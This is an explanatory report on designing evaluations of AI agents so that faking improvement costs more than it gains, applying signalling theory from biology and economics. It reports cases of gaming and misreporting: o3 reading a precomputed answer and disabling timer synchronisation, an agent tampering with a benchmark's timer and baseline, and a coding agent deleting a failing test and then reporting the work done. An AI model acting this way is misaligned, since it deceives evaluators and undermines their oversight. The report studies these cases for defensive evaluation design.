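# Designing evaluations where reported AI improvement is costly to fake

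## What an agent reports and who has to believe it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, running commands, reading the results and choosing the next step. Companies now use agents to speed up software, train other models and rewrite the code that the agents run on. The agent usually reports how much better the result is, and somebody has to decide whether to believe it. That decision is hard because interfering with a measurement can be much less work than improving the thing it measures.

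Biologists and economists have studied the same difficulty for decades in signalling theory. A job applicant knows more about their own ability than the employer does, and gains by overstating it. A bird choosing a mate faces much the same problem as the employer. Signalling theorists work out when a receiver can rely on such a message, and much of their answer depends on what the sender would lose by sending a false one. For AI agents, the question is how to design an evaluation in which an agent would lose more than it gains by faking an improvement.

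### One task, three pieces of evidence

In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) told agents to make each of 32 working scientific programs run faster, including one that simulates airflow around a wing section. The agent has eight hours. It may rewrite the source code or change the compiler options, and it may run a public test as often as it likes. The test rebuilds the program, runs it on a couple of inputs and shows whether the output is still correct and how long the run took. After the agent finishes, a separate program that it never sees rebuilds the code, runs it on further inputs and computes the score. A collection of tasks with fixed scoring rules, like this one, is called a benchmark, and the part that turns a result into a score is called the grader.

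The agent finishes such a job with a changed program and a speedup measured in its own tests. It often provides a written account as well. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes similar tasks in which the agent must also submit notes on its changes and a report of the new timings.

The program, the speedup and the written summary are different pieces of evidence. Anyone with a suitable computer can run the program and time it again. The speedup depends on the program, but also on the timer, the inputs, the machine and the older version it is compared with. The summary is only text the model generated, and a false one takes no more effort to write than a true one. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers who test agents, gives the example of a booking agent that finishes by writing "Your flight has been booked". The outcome that matters is whether a reservation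 exists in the database. Thaman's scoring rule for speed-up tasks likewise counts only the time that the grader measures and uses the agent's own figures at most as a consistency check.

An agent's measured result can be misleading even when its written account is accurate. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case involving OpenAI's model o3. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had told o3 to write a fast kernel, which is a small program for a graphics processor. o3's code searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed, and returned it. The code also switched off the synchronisation step that the timer needed to register the real running time. The output was correct and the measured time was close to zero, but the code did none of the computation. In a code comment, o3 accurately wrote that the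 shortcut involved "no GPU work".

Raising a score this way, by defeating the measurement instead of doing the task, is called reward hacking. METR's staff look for it by reading the trajectories of runs with suspiciously high scores. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's reasoning, commands and outputs during a run.

In signalling theory, the agent is the sender, and whoever decides whether to accept its claim is the receiver, or evaluator. The receiver can be a person, an organisation or an automated grader. A signal is anything the sender produces that changes what the receiver believes or does, so the program, the speedup and the summary are all signals. The quality is the hidden property the receiver cares about, here the real size of the improvement. Biologists call a signal honest if it is right often enough for the receiver to gain by acting on it, whether or not the sender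 is sincere.

### What exactly got better

In most reports, the agent claims that an artefact, such as a program or a trained model, is better than it was. The agent is the sender, and the receiver is the engineer who assigned the work or the grader standing in for the engineer. The claim is narrow. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which also had agents speed up programs, treats every speedup as an "environment-conditioned claim", one that holds for a particular workload, machine and compiler and may fail on others. Still, the receiver has the artefact and can test it again.

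A claim that the agent itself has improved is broader, because it covers tasks that nobody has tried yet. It is also less clear what the claim is about, because an agent consists of a model and its scaffolding (many engineers say "harness"), the software that gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it issues and manages its memory. Cui and colleagues ran one model, Claude Opus 4.7, in two different scaffolds. On a text-processing task, the program became 23.5 times faster under one scaffold and 1.04 times faster under the other. These were single runs, and the averages over all twelve tasks were much closer, at 7.4 and 6.7, so the gap on one task proves little about either scaffold. It is still a good reason to report scores for the combination of model and scaffold, not for the model alone.

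The sender of a claim about an agent may be the team that built it or an agent working on its own code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of the second case, a system called AIDE², in which the receiver is an automatic rule that keeps or discards each rewrite.

When a developer announces that its new model is more capable or better behaved than the last, it is sending a signal to many receivers. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, lists users, regulators, competitors and the public among them. Outside testers such as METR, which evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also belong on the list. Rosenstock counts every visible output of a company as a possible signal, including what the company leaves unsaid. On this view, public commitments to behave ethically cannot signal good intent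 on their own, because a company can publish them without changing anything else, and a signal has to reliably accompany good behaviour.

Claims about artefacts, agents and models often depend on one another. A developer receives a claim when an agent reports a better training method, and makes one when it announces the model that the method produced. If the agent's report was false and the developer believed it, the developer repeats the falsehood in good faith. The error is much easier to catch at the first step, where somebody can rerun the single program or training run in question.

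### A difference has two ends

All these claims compare a "before" with an "after". For running times the usual comparison is a ratio:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{B}{T}$$

Here *B* is the running time of the original program, the baseline, and *T* is the running time of the new one. Liu and colleagues score the fraction of running time that the agent saved:

$$r = C \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{T}{B}\right)$$

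*C* is 1 if the output passes the correctness checks and 0 if it fails them. A correct program that runs twice as fast scores 0.5, and one that runs no faster scores 0.

Suppose an agent has honestly cut a run from 100 seconds to 80, for a speedup of 1.25 and a score of 0.2. It could fake a speedup of 2 and a score of 0.5 by making the timer show either 50 seconds for the new program or 160 seconds for the old one, while leaving the other time unchanged. The ratio is the same either way, so you can't tell from it which time was faked.

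Thaman describes an agent that was asked to make a matrix multiplication run four times faster. It edited the benchmark so that the timer repeated the measurement twice instead of ten times, added 50 milliseconds to the baseline, and made a superficial change to the program. The reported speedup was 5.1×, and the changes to the benchmark accounted for 4.7× of it. If those factors multiply, the real gain was under 10 per cent. Thaman reconstructed the example from patterns that recurred across many runs, so the figures illustrate the method but don't measure how often it works.

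A weak "before" measurement can also arise without tampering. Liu and colleagues ran one unchanged version of GROMACS, a program that simulates the motion of molecules, under different build and runtime settings. Its speed ranged from 0.29 to 2.12 times the baseline. Someone who timed the "before" under the slowest settings and the "after" under the fastest could report a sevenfold speedup without changing the code.

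In Accelerate Bench, poor baseline settings appear to explain only a small share of the agents' gains. When the hidden grader timed the untouched programs against their own baselines, the ratios fell between 0.92 and 1.02, so programs that nobody had improved were measured as roughly unchanged. Liu and colleagues also recomputed the results against a stronger baseline that differed from the original only in its configuration. The agents' scores, which ranged from 25.5 to 67.4 out of 100, each fell by between 0.5 and 2.4 points. PERFOPT-Bench calls for more care because its designers deliberately wrote slow starting programs. A ninefold speedup there partly reflects how much inefficiency they put in.

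Test scores also depend on both the agent and the test. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Autoresearch* that a low score can come from a broken task or a faulty grader as well as from a hard task. If someone repairs the task between two measurements, the score goes up even though the agent has not changed.

Claims about behaviour are just as easy to fake. Thaman recorded reward hacking by o3 in 11.8% of runs on standard tasks and 19.6% on harder versions of them. A developer could therefore report a 40% fall in reward hacking without changing the model, by testing it first on the harder tasks and then on the standard ones.

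### Incentives for a system that may want nothing

Biologists describe deception without assuming that the deceiver wants something, although speaking of an agent's incentive to fake a result suggests that it does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) applies to AI a scale of deception that Mitchell and Thompson proposed for animals in 1986. The scale runs from the stick insect at the bottom, whose body misleads without any deliberate act, to the poker player at the top, whose bluff depends on a belief about how the opponent will react.

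*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adopts a definition of deception from research on animal signals, with one small change, because that definition does not require anyone to establish what the system intends. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) develops its own version, in which a signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief from it that differs from the sender's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and so brings the sender an actual or potential benefit. Referring to the sender's belief is awkward in a definition meant to avoid mental states. The paper's looser wording, under which the signal regularly produces false beliefs and the receiver's resulting actions favour the sender, is easier to apply. An ordinary hallucination, such as a timing the model got wrong, falls outside the definition because the system gains nothing from the receiver's response.

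An animal benefits by leaving more offspring, and the nearest equivalent for a model comes through training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that whatever led to high scores has more influence next time. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* generalizes this to the principle that a pattern of computation inside a model gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected. If a grader gives full marks to a faked speedup, the pattern that produced the fake grows stronger, much as camouflage spreads among insects when predators overlook the better-hidden ones.

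Selection can find such tricks even when no mind is involved. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures by keeping the best scorers of each generation. They found that exploiting a loophole in the measure is often simpler than achieving the intended result. For example, if jumping is scored by the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reaches, a tall creature can score well without ever jumping.

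There is some evidence that the same thing happens in language models. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3, which was then trained mostly to imitate good examples, reward-hacked in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was then trained by reinforcement learning. Because all of their later training differed, the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the gap, but the gap is large and appeared in all four families of tasks.

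Developers add a second round of selection when they test a model and decide whether to release it or change its training. This can remove a model that cheats, but it can also favour one that merely does well on the developer's tests.

The selection account is incomplete, because training cannot reinforce a trick that the model never tries, and habits from the initial training on text persist. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also acknowledges that the account leaves out how reflection and deliberation affect what an AI system pursues. That omission matters for evaluators because a system that reasons about its grader can adapt its fakes to the checks it expects, which makes it more like the poker player than the stick insect. o3 also does not appear to have misunderstood its instructions. After it had produced a plan for the kernel hack, METR asked it whether the plan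 was in line with the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

Models receive no reward for their scores in METR's evaluations, so the cheating that appears there is probably a habit from training, where it was rewarded. An evaluator who wants to deter faking therefore has to influence which behaviour is selected, by making fakes score badly in training or by blocking the release of models that produce them. A warning at test time may do very little. In one METR task, o3 still planned a reward hack in most runs after METR added instructions not to cheat.

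## The conditions that keep biological signals honest

A peahen that prefers long tails gives every male a reason to grow one, including the weak males she would do better to avoid. If weak and strong males all grew long tails, she could not use tail length to tell them apart, and hens that ignored tails would do just as well. Biologists therefore need to explain what stops weak males from growing long tails.

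In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that the burden of a long tail stops weak males from faking strength. A long tail makes it harder to escape a predator, so a male that survives with one must have strength to spare. Zahavi called such a trait a handicap and came to argue that every reliable signal works this way, a claim biologists call the handicap principle. On this view a signal has to be a burden, even a wasteful one, because only a sender with plenty can bear it.

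Even biologists who defend part of Zahavi's principle now reject it as a general rule. An evaluator who applied it literally would make tests long and expensive for every AI agent that took them, but the theory that replaced it leads to different advice.

### Spence's degrees and Grafen's peacocks

Two years before Zahavi, the economist Michael Spence modelled a similar problem in the job market. Employers can see how much education an applicant has, but not how productive they are. In Spence's simplest example, a productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less productive one is worth 1. Education adds nothing to either worker's output. A unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 and the productive worker 0.5, perhaps because the productive worker finds studying easier.

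Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement raises either worker's pay by 1. The less productive worker would have to spend *y*, which is worthwhile only if *y* is below 1. The productive worker would have to spend *y*/2, which is worthwhile if *y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even though the education is useless on the job.

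Requirements of 1.1 and 1.9 work equally well, but the first costs the productive worker 0.55 and the second costs 0.95. The extra 0.40 gives the employer no more information. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) point out in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* that Spence never proposed that a sender must bear a handicap for the signal to be honest.

Zahavi's idea remained contested among biologists until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that appeared to prove it. The example in that model gives a male's fitness as

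$$w = p^r \cdot q^a$$

Here *w* is the male's fitness, roughly his expected success in leaving offspring, and *a* is how strongly he advertises, for instance by the length of his tail. His quality, *q*, is a number between 0 and 1. The female's response, *p*, is how much of some resource she gives him, such as a chance to mate, and the constant *r* sets how much her response adds to his reproductive success. The first factor, *p^r*, is his reproductive success if he survives, and the second, *q^a*, is his chance of surviving.

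Each extra unit of advertising multiplies a male's chance of survival by his quality, *q*. A male with a quality of 0.9 loses a tenth of his chance, and a male with a quality of 0.5 loses half. Suppose the extra unit also improves females' response enough to raise reproductive success by 50 per cent. The stronger male's fitness is then multiplied by 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so he gains from the extra advertising, while the weaker male's is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so he loses.

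### What the honest sender has to pay

Grafen concluded that any signal of quality must be a handicap. Hurd (1995), in *Communication in Discrete Action–Response Games*, tested that conclusion in nearly the simplest possible signalling game. The sender has high or low quality and chooses whether to signal. The receiver sees only the signal, then accepts or rejects the sender. Every sender wants to be accepted, but the receiver gains only by accepting high-quality senders.

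Let *V* be the value of acceptance to the sender, *C_H* the cost of signalling for a high-quality sender, and *C_L* the cost for a low-quality one. Honest signalling is stable if

$$C_L > V > C_H$$

A high-quality sender then gains by signalling, and a low-quality sender would lose. When everyone is honest, low-quality senders do not signal, so no one incurs *C_L*. The condition puts no lower limit on *C_H*, the cost that high-quality senders do incur, so it can be zero or even negative. Hurd imagines a bird that catches insects in flight and flies better with a long tail. If strong males can grow the tail at no cost but it is too costly for weak males, females can rely on it as a sign of strength, even though it makes the strong males better off.

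Hurd doubted that free signals would turn up where quality varies by degrees. In 2001 Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that they are possible there too. Their simplest illustration has a sender of quality *q* advertise a quality *s* at a cost of

$$D(q,s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le q \\ \infty & \text{if } s > q \end{cases}$$

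If honest signals had no cost and exaggeration were fatal, every sender would tell the truth. No real animal faces such costs, but Lachmann and colleagues proved that a smooth cost curve can bring the cost of honesty as close to zero as one likes, provided that it bends sharply enough near the truth. If the cost of exaggeration rises only gradually, honest senders do bear a cost. In 2023 Számadó, Zachar and colleagues extended the result to a much wider class of games in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. They found that the cost to an honest sender has no effect on whether honesty is stable.

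Thomas Getty had meanwhile objected to the word "handicap" because he saw a strong male's tail as an efficient investment that yields more offspring than the same tail would for a weak male. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) build on this in *A general signalling theory* and argue that biologists should drop the handicap principle altogether. They explain honesty by what this report calls a differential trade-off, in which signalling brings a net benefit only to senders that have the quality being signalled. Grafen's formula contains such a trade-off, so they think Grafen's mathematics was sound but the interpretation was wrong.

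Signals can stay honest when senders differ in how much they gain from a response, even if signaling is equally risky for all of them. Begging may be as risky for a hungry chick as for a full one, since a predator can hear either. But food benefits the hungry chick more, so there is a level of risk that only the hungry chick will accept.

### Four tests with a reward of ten

The condition applies easily to an AI agent taking a test. Suppose that passing is worth 10 to the agent, in units of whatever affects its behaviour, and that the evaluator rewards every pass. An able agent passes by doing the work, but an unable one can pass only by faking, and the cost of faking includes any risk of being caught.

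| Cost to able agent | Cost to unable agent | Able agent's net gain | Unable agent's net gain | Who passes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 3 | 14 | 7 | −4 | Able only |
| 0 | 14 | 10 | −4 | Able only |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | Both |
| 9 | 20 | 1 | −10 | Able only |

If passing costs an able agent 3 and an agent without the ability 14, a pass is good evidence of ability. It would be equally good evidence if passing cost the able agent 0, so the able agent's cost of 3 does not make the result more believable.

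When passing takes 8 units of effort for each agent, the test is demanding but useless. Both agents gain by passing, so the evaluator cannot tell them apart. Anyone who judged the test by how much effort passing takes would rate it above the one that takes no effort.

Costs of 9 and 20 keep the test honest but leave the able agent with almost nothing. Some biological models have an even worse outcome. Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game* (2013) describes a 1997 result by Carl Bergstrom and colleagues in which honesty costs so much that senders and receivers would both be better off if the signal had never evolved.

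The reward matters as much as the costs. If a pass becomes worth 15 instead of 10, the unable agent in the first row can spend 14 on a fake and still gain 1. So a test that was reliable when little depended on it can become unreliable once a company uses it to decide which model to release, even if nobody has changed the test.

### An experiment with 196 students

It is hard to change how much a peacock's tail burdens the bird without changing anything else, so Számadó, Samu and Takács had 196 students in Budapest play the signalling game for money. In each round, a computer secretly made half of the senders high-quality and half low-quality. Each sender chose one of two meaningless symbols, and a receiver who saw only the symbol decided whether to hand over a resource. A sender who got the resource earned 1,200 forints. The receiver earned the same amount for giving it to a high-quality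 sender or withholding it from a low-quality one.

The experiment had nine versions, which combined three prices with three trade-offs. Depending on the price, high-quality senders paid 100 forints to use the stronger symbol, used it free or received 100 forints for using it. Depending on the trade-off, the stronger symbol cost the same as the weaker one, 1,500 forints more for everybody, or 1,500 more for low-quality senders and 200 more for high-quality ones. Only the last trade-off meets Hurd's condition, because 1,500 is more than the prize of 1,200 forints and 200 is less.

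Under that arrangement, 71% of signals matched the sender's quality, compared with 56% when the stronger symbol cost everyone 1,500 extra and 49%, about chance level, when the symbols cost the same. The price high-quality senders paid made no significant difference. Signals were honest 60% of the time when those senders paid, 57% when the symbol was free and 59% when they earned money by using it.

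The prices differed by at most 200 forints, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of much larger costs. But it is evidence against the claim that an honest sender has to pay something. Honesty was also far from complete. Even in the last rounds of the favourable versions, only about 65% of high-quality senders used the stronger symbol, while more than 90% of low-quality senders used the weaker one. Receivers made the right decision 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

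The receivers' imperfect trust did not remove the senders' incentive to be honest. In the favourable versions, receivers gave the resource to 80% of senders who used the stronger symbol and 36% of those who used the weaker one. Switching to the stronger symbol was therefore worth about 530 forints on average, still between 200 and 1,500.

### Who still talks about costly signals

Many biologists still write about "costly signalling", some for a considered reason. In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues separate the handicap principle, which they call false, from a narrower handicap hypothesis. The hypothesis is that in some species, animals stay honest because signals cost poor senders more, and the honest senders happen to pay a substantial cost as well. They worry that attacks on the principle have led outsiders to think the hypothesis is illogical too.

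They place free signals and costly ones at two ends of a single range. The same reasoning explains both, and the shape of the cost curve determines how much an honest sender gives up. A peacock's tail probably can't be free up to the size that matches the bird's true quality and ruinous a centimetre beyond it. Real peacocks may well bear a substantial cost, even though that cost is not what makes the tail reliable.

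Számadó, Zachar and Penn reply that the word "cost" has caused decades of confusion, because researchers kept measuring what honest animals spend when they should have been asking what a cheat would lose. They also say there is no unambiguous evidence for Zahavi's wasteful signals.

Chisausky and colleagues object in turn to the language of efficiency that Getty favoured. They construct a case in which signalling is honest even though the better sender gets less benefit per unit of cost than the worse one. On their account, honesty requires only that senders of different quality do best with different signals. Both camps agree that the potential cost of cheating keeps senders honest, which is the point that matters for designing a test.

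### Punishment, shared interests and repeated dealings

The receivers of a signal can keep it honest by punishing cheats. Male house sparrows have a black bib, and a larger bib goes with greater fighting ability. The feathers take very little energy to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength. Paper wasps similarly attack individuals with misleading facial markings, and in both species these fights don't occur when every animal signals honestly.

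Lachmann and colleagues argue that sparrows can use a signal that takes little to produce because a rival can check it by coming closer or starting a fight. A peahen can't check a male's genetic quality before she chooses, because it only shows up later in her offspring, so the tail itself has to be a burden to produce. Similarly, an evaluator can check some claims about AI quickly, for example by rerunning a program that an agent says is faster and rejecting the claim the same day if it's false. But an evaluator can't immediately check a claim that a new model will behave well for the next year, which is closer to the peahen's problem.

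Punishment has another advantage over a built-in cost. Evolution favours senders that produce a convincing signal with less effort, which can gradually reduce the built-in cost. Senders have no such control over a penalty that the receiver imposes. But receivers make mistakes. If sparrows respond to slight exaggeration with severe attacks, a sparrow that misreads an honest bib will start a damaging fight with a bird that didn't exaggerate. An evaluator who disqualifies agents for suspected cheating likewise risks disqualifying honest ones.

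When sender and receiver want the same outcome, honesty needs no enforcement. The interests of close relatives often nearly align, because a chick that takes too much food deprives siblings that share its genes. When interests align, even cheap talk, a message that is equally easy to send whether it is true or false, can be informative. When interests differ, repeated dealings can help, since a receiver can respond to a lie by ignoring the sender's later signals. This deters lying only to the extent that the sender needs the receiver's future trust.

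Index signals are another kind, which a physical constraint prevents a sender from producing unless it has the quality being signaled. Biologists disagree about how many supposed examples are impossible to fake and how many can be faked, but only in ways that would do the sender more harm than good.

### When some cheating persists

Suppose that faking costs the unable agent 8 and honest work costs the able agent 3, with a reward of 10 as before. If the evaluator accepts every pass, every unable agent gains by faking. If most agents are unable and all of them fake, the evaluator does better to reject every pass. But agents then no longer gain by faking, and once fakes become rare, the evaluator does better to accept passes again.

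Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger showed in 2013 that such a system can settle between complete honesty and complete distrust, in what theorists call a hybrid equilibrium. In Quanta Magazine's peacock example, strong males always grow long tails, some weak males grow them too, and peahens accept a long-tailed male only some of the time.

The mixture follows from the payoffs. In a mating game from *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, the female gets 2 for accepting a high-quality male, 0 for accepting a low-quality one and 1 for refusing. Give the evaluator those payoffs, and suppose that 20 agents in 100 are able:

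- The evaluator is indifferent between accepting and rejecting a pass when half of all passes are genuine. The 20 able agents all pass, so 20 of the 80 unable agents must be faking.
- An unable agent is indifferent between faking and giving up when its expected reward equals its cost of 8. The evaluator must therefore accept 80% of passes.

At these rates, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. The able agent still makes an average profit of 5, so it keeps taking the test.

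In this model, raising the cost of faking from 8 to 9 increases the equilibrium acceptance rate to 90%, but a quarter of the unable agents still fake. Able agents benefit, while the evaluator's average payoff stays at 1, which is what it would get by rejecting everybody. The evaluator begins to profit from the test only when the cost of faking exceeds 10, because faking is then unprofitable and stops.

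Partly honest (hybrid) signalling may also evolve more easily than fully honest, costly (handicap) signalling. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated evolution in 1,000 random versions of a game between a parent and a begging child, each from 1,000 starting populations. In almost half of the games where handicap signalling was possible, hardly any starting populations evolved it. Hybrid equilibria were significantly more likely to evolve in the games that allowed them. Kane and Zollman drew the costs and benefits at random, so the simulations don't show how common either outcome is in nature. They also found that populations near the hybrid equilibrium tend to circle it, with trust and deception rising and falling in turn, so a low rate of cheating in one period doesn't reliably predict a low rate in the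 next.

*When honesty and cheating pay off* lists mantis shrimps, fiddler crabs and American goldfinches among the species that bluff in fights. Documented hybrid equilibria are much rarer than documented bluffing. *Cloaked in Color* (Johndrow, 2025) describes one in a hummingbird, the white-necked jacobin. Some females have the bright plumage of males, so other birds are less aggressive towards them and they get better access to nectar. According to Zollman, who worked on the study, the disguise would stop working if every female had it.

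Other cases are ambiguous. Blue-footed booby parents sometimes ignore a begging chick for up to 20 minutes and then feed it, which looks as if they only partly trust the begging. But the biologist Hugh Drummond told Quanta Magazine that the parents may be waiting for the food to digest enough to bring up.

### Raise the cost of faking

An evaluator should therefore raise the cost of faking rather than the cost of the test. With the earlier costs of 3 and 8, the evaluator could lengthen the task, adding 4 to the cost for everyone. The costs become 7 and 12, which makes the test honest but cuts the able agent's gain from 7 to 3. Alternatively, the evaluator could add a check that honest work passes automatically and a fake passes only with 4 more units of effort. The costs become 3 and 12, and the able agent keeps its gain of 7.

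The task can also be too long. Adding 8 to everyone's cost raises the costs to 11 and 16, and then no agent has a reason to take the test. If both agents' costs start at 8, a longer task never helps, because both drop out at the same point.

The hidden grader in Accelerate Bench is the second kind of measure. When it runs the program on new inputs, an agent that really made the program faster has nothing extra to do, while one that stored the answers to the public test has to guess inputs it has never seen.

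### Where agents differ from animals

An able AI agent may have an easier way to get a high score than doing the work, whereas even a strong peacock can get a long tail only by growing one. If honest work takes the agent 3 units of effort and editing the test's timer takes 1, the agent gains more by editing the timer, and a pass no longer shows that it did the work. Skill probably makes both easier, since an agent that writes good code is also well equipped to find a flaw in the grader. An evaluation that takes a weak agent 14 units of effort to fake could take a strong one only 1. The evaluator therefore has to estimate how much effort faking would take the most capable agent that will be tested, and check that honest work would take that agent less.

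Costs, like rewards, shape an agent's behaviour only through training and selection. When an agent spends eight hours on a task, its operator pays. Rejecting a faked result in one run does not by itself make the agent less likely to fake the next. The developer may have a reputation to protect, but a new copy of the model usually has no memory of being caught.

The idea of a stable balance is also less secure in AI evaluation. Biologists use it for populations that have had many generations to adjust. Developers replace their models within months and evaluators keep rewriting their tests, so the two sides may never reach such a balance. Because every copy of a model has the same weights, a trick learned in one training run can appear in every copy on the day of release.

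Unlike a peahen, who can't redesign a male's tail or look up how he grew it, an evaluator can choose the task, keep the scoring program out of the agent's reach and read the trajectory afterwards. This gives the evaluator a good deal of control over how hard it is to fake an improvement.

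## What an agent's own account can tell

An evaluator has no such control over the summary an agent writes when it finishes. The summary is what economists call cheap talk, because it is as easy to write when it is false as when it is true. The same applies to a success message, or to the mark out of ten that an agent gives its own work when asked. Economists have shown that how much a receiver can still learn from such messages depends on how far the sender's interests differ from the receiver's.

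### An agent that wants 0.05 too much

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, introduced the standard model. The sender knows its quality, *t*, and can send any message for free. The receiver reads the message and chooses an action, which here is a rating, *a*. The receiver wants the rating to equal the quality, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount *b*, the bias. In the usual worked example, quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side's loss is the square of its distance from the rating it wants:

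$$U_R = -(a-t)^2 \qquad U_S = -(a-t-b)^2$$

Suppose the bias is 0.05, so an agent whose improvement is worth 0.60 would like a rating of 0.65. If the evaluator believes every number, the agent reports 0.65. If the evaluator learns to subtract 0.05, the agent reports 0.70. The agent gains by adding a little more whatever the correction is, so reports that reveal the exact value cannot last.

Vague reports can be credible. Suppose the agent says only which of a few ranges its quality falls in, and the evaluator gives the rating in the middle of that range. Most agents then have no reason to lie, because claiming the next range up would bring a rating far higher than they want. Only agents just below a boundary are tempted. The arrangement is stable if an agent on the boundary is indifferent between the two ratings, which requires each range to be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.2.

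Three ranges with widths *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4 fill the scale when *w* is about 0.13:

| Message | True quality | Rating |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

An agent at the upper boundary, 0.47, wants a rating of 0.52, which is equally far from 0.30 and 0.73. A fourth range won't fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2. So the agent can convey at most three distinct messages, however many words it has available.

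Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium in a much wider class of preferences divides the scale in this way. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof and repaired them, and the theorem stands.)

The highest claims are the least informative. When an agent reports a poor result, its actual performance lies within a range of 0.13, but when it reports an excellent one, that range is four times as wide. This makes sense, since an agent that wants to look better than it is has little reason to pretend to be bad.

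Even three messages cut the typical error of the evaluator's rating from 0.29 to 0.13. With a bias of 0.01 there could be seven messages, and with 0.1 only two. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the evaluator learns nothing. Whatever the bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the evaluator ignores the messages and the agent, having no reason to choose them carefully, sends noise.

### An agent that always wants the top rating

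A small fixed bias might fit a contractor who has to maintain the program afterwards. The contractor would like a flattering rating, but not one so high that customers depend on speed the program doesn't have. A small fixed bias fits a model trained on a grader's score less well, because a higher score always strengthens the behaviour that led to it, whatever the true quality.

If one message led to a higher rating than another, every agent, even the worst, would send the message with the higher rating. All the messages in use must therefore lead to the same rating, which is the average of 0.5 that the evaluator would have given without asking.

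There is an exception when quality has more than one dimension. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, MIT course notes, gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller profits equally from either sale and so has no reason to lie about which good is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, an agent that has written two versions of a program might truthfully point to the faster one, even if its estimate of either speedup is worthless. An evaluator could therefore learn more by asking an agent to rank its attempts than by asking it to grade them. But if the agent has even a slight reason of its own to prefer one version, that reason may determine its answer. Wolitzky doubts for a similar reason that truthful equilibria of this kind are robust.

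### What a cost of lying restores

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added a penalty for false claims to the model. The penalty might come from random audits, from the work of falsifying records or from a plain dislike of lying. For a language model, the nearest thing to a dislike of lying is a habit left by training that marked false statements down. If the agent claims a quality of *m*, its payoff becomes

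$$-(a-t-b)^2 - k(m-t)^2$$

where *k* sets how much lying costs. When *k* is 1, a claim that misses the truth by 0.1 hurts the agent as much as a rating that misses its wish by 0.1.

Take a bias of 0.25, the smallest at which cheap talk conveys nothing. Solving Kartik's equations for several costs of lying gives:

| Cost of lying (*k*) | Qualities the evaluator can work out exactly | Largest exaggeration among them |
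|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | None | – |
| 0.25 | Below 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 1 | Below 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 4 | Below 0.90 | 0.06 |

The agent's claims carry some information again, but they are inflated. When *k* is 1, an agent with a quality of 0.30 claims 0.52, and one with 0.50 claims 0.74. The evaluator knows the pattern, so it reads 0.52 as 0.30. The agent still has to exaggerate, because the evaluator would also discount a truthful claim of 0.30 and rate the agent 0.13.

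Agents near the top of the scale run out of room to exaggerate, so every agent above 0.66 claims a perfect 1. The evaluator can't tell these agents apart and can only give them all their group's average, 0.83. As lying gets easier, the cut-off falls towards 0 and nearly every agent claims a 1.

To correct for an agent's inflated claims, an evaluator has to know the agent's bias and how much it loses by lying. The evaluator could estimate the usual exaggeration by comparing past claims with measured results, but the estimate may be wrong for the next model.

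There is some evidence that people behave as Kartik's model predicts. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) ran a laboratory experiment in which senders could use free messages, burn money to show that they were serious, or do both. Senders preferred free messages, and high-quality senders began to burn money only as their interests moved further from the receiver's. A model with lying costs fitted the data best. Evaluators have to infer an AI agent's lying costs from its behavior.

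### How often coding agents oversell

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked for misleading accounts in about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. A language model judged each session against a rubric and flagged overselling if the agent made its work look more complete or better checked than the record supported. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

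In one session, a user asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent couldn't get one of them to work and deleted it. It noted the deletion in its reasoning, but in its summary it listed "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick.

The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own, or roughly 1% overall. Differences in users, tasks or models could explain the gap. Zhang also warns against using the data to compare models, because each worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

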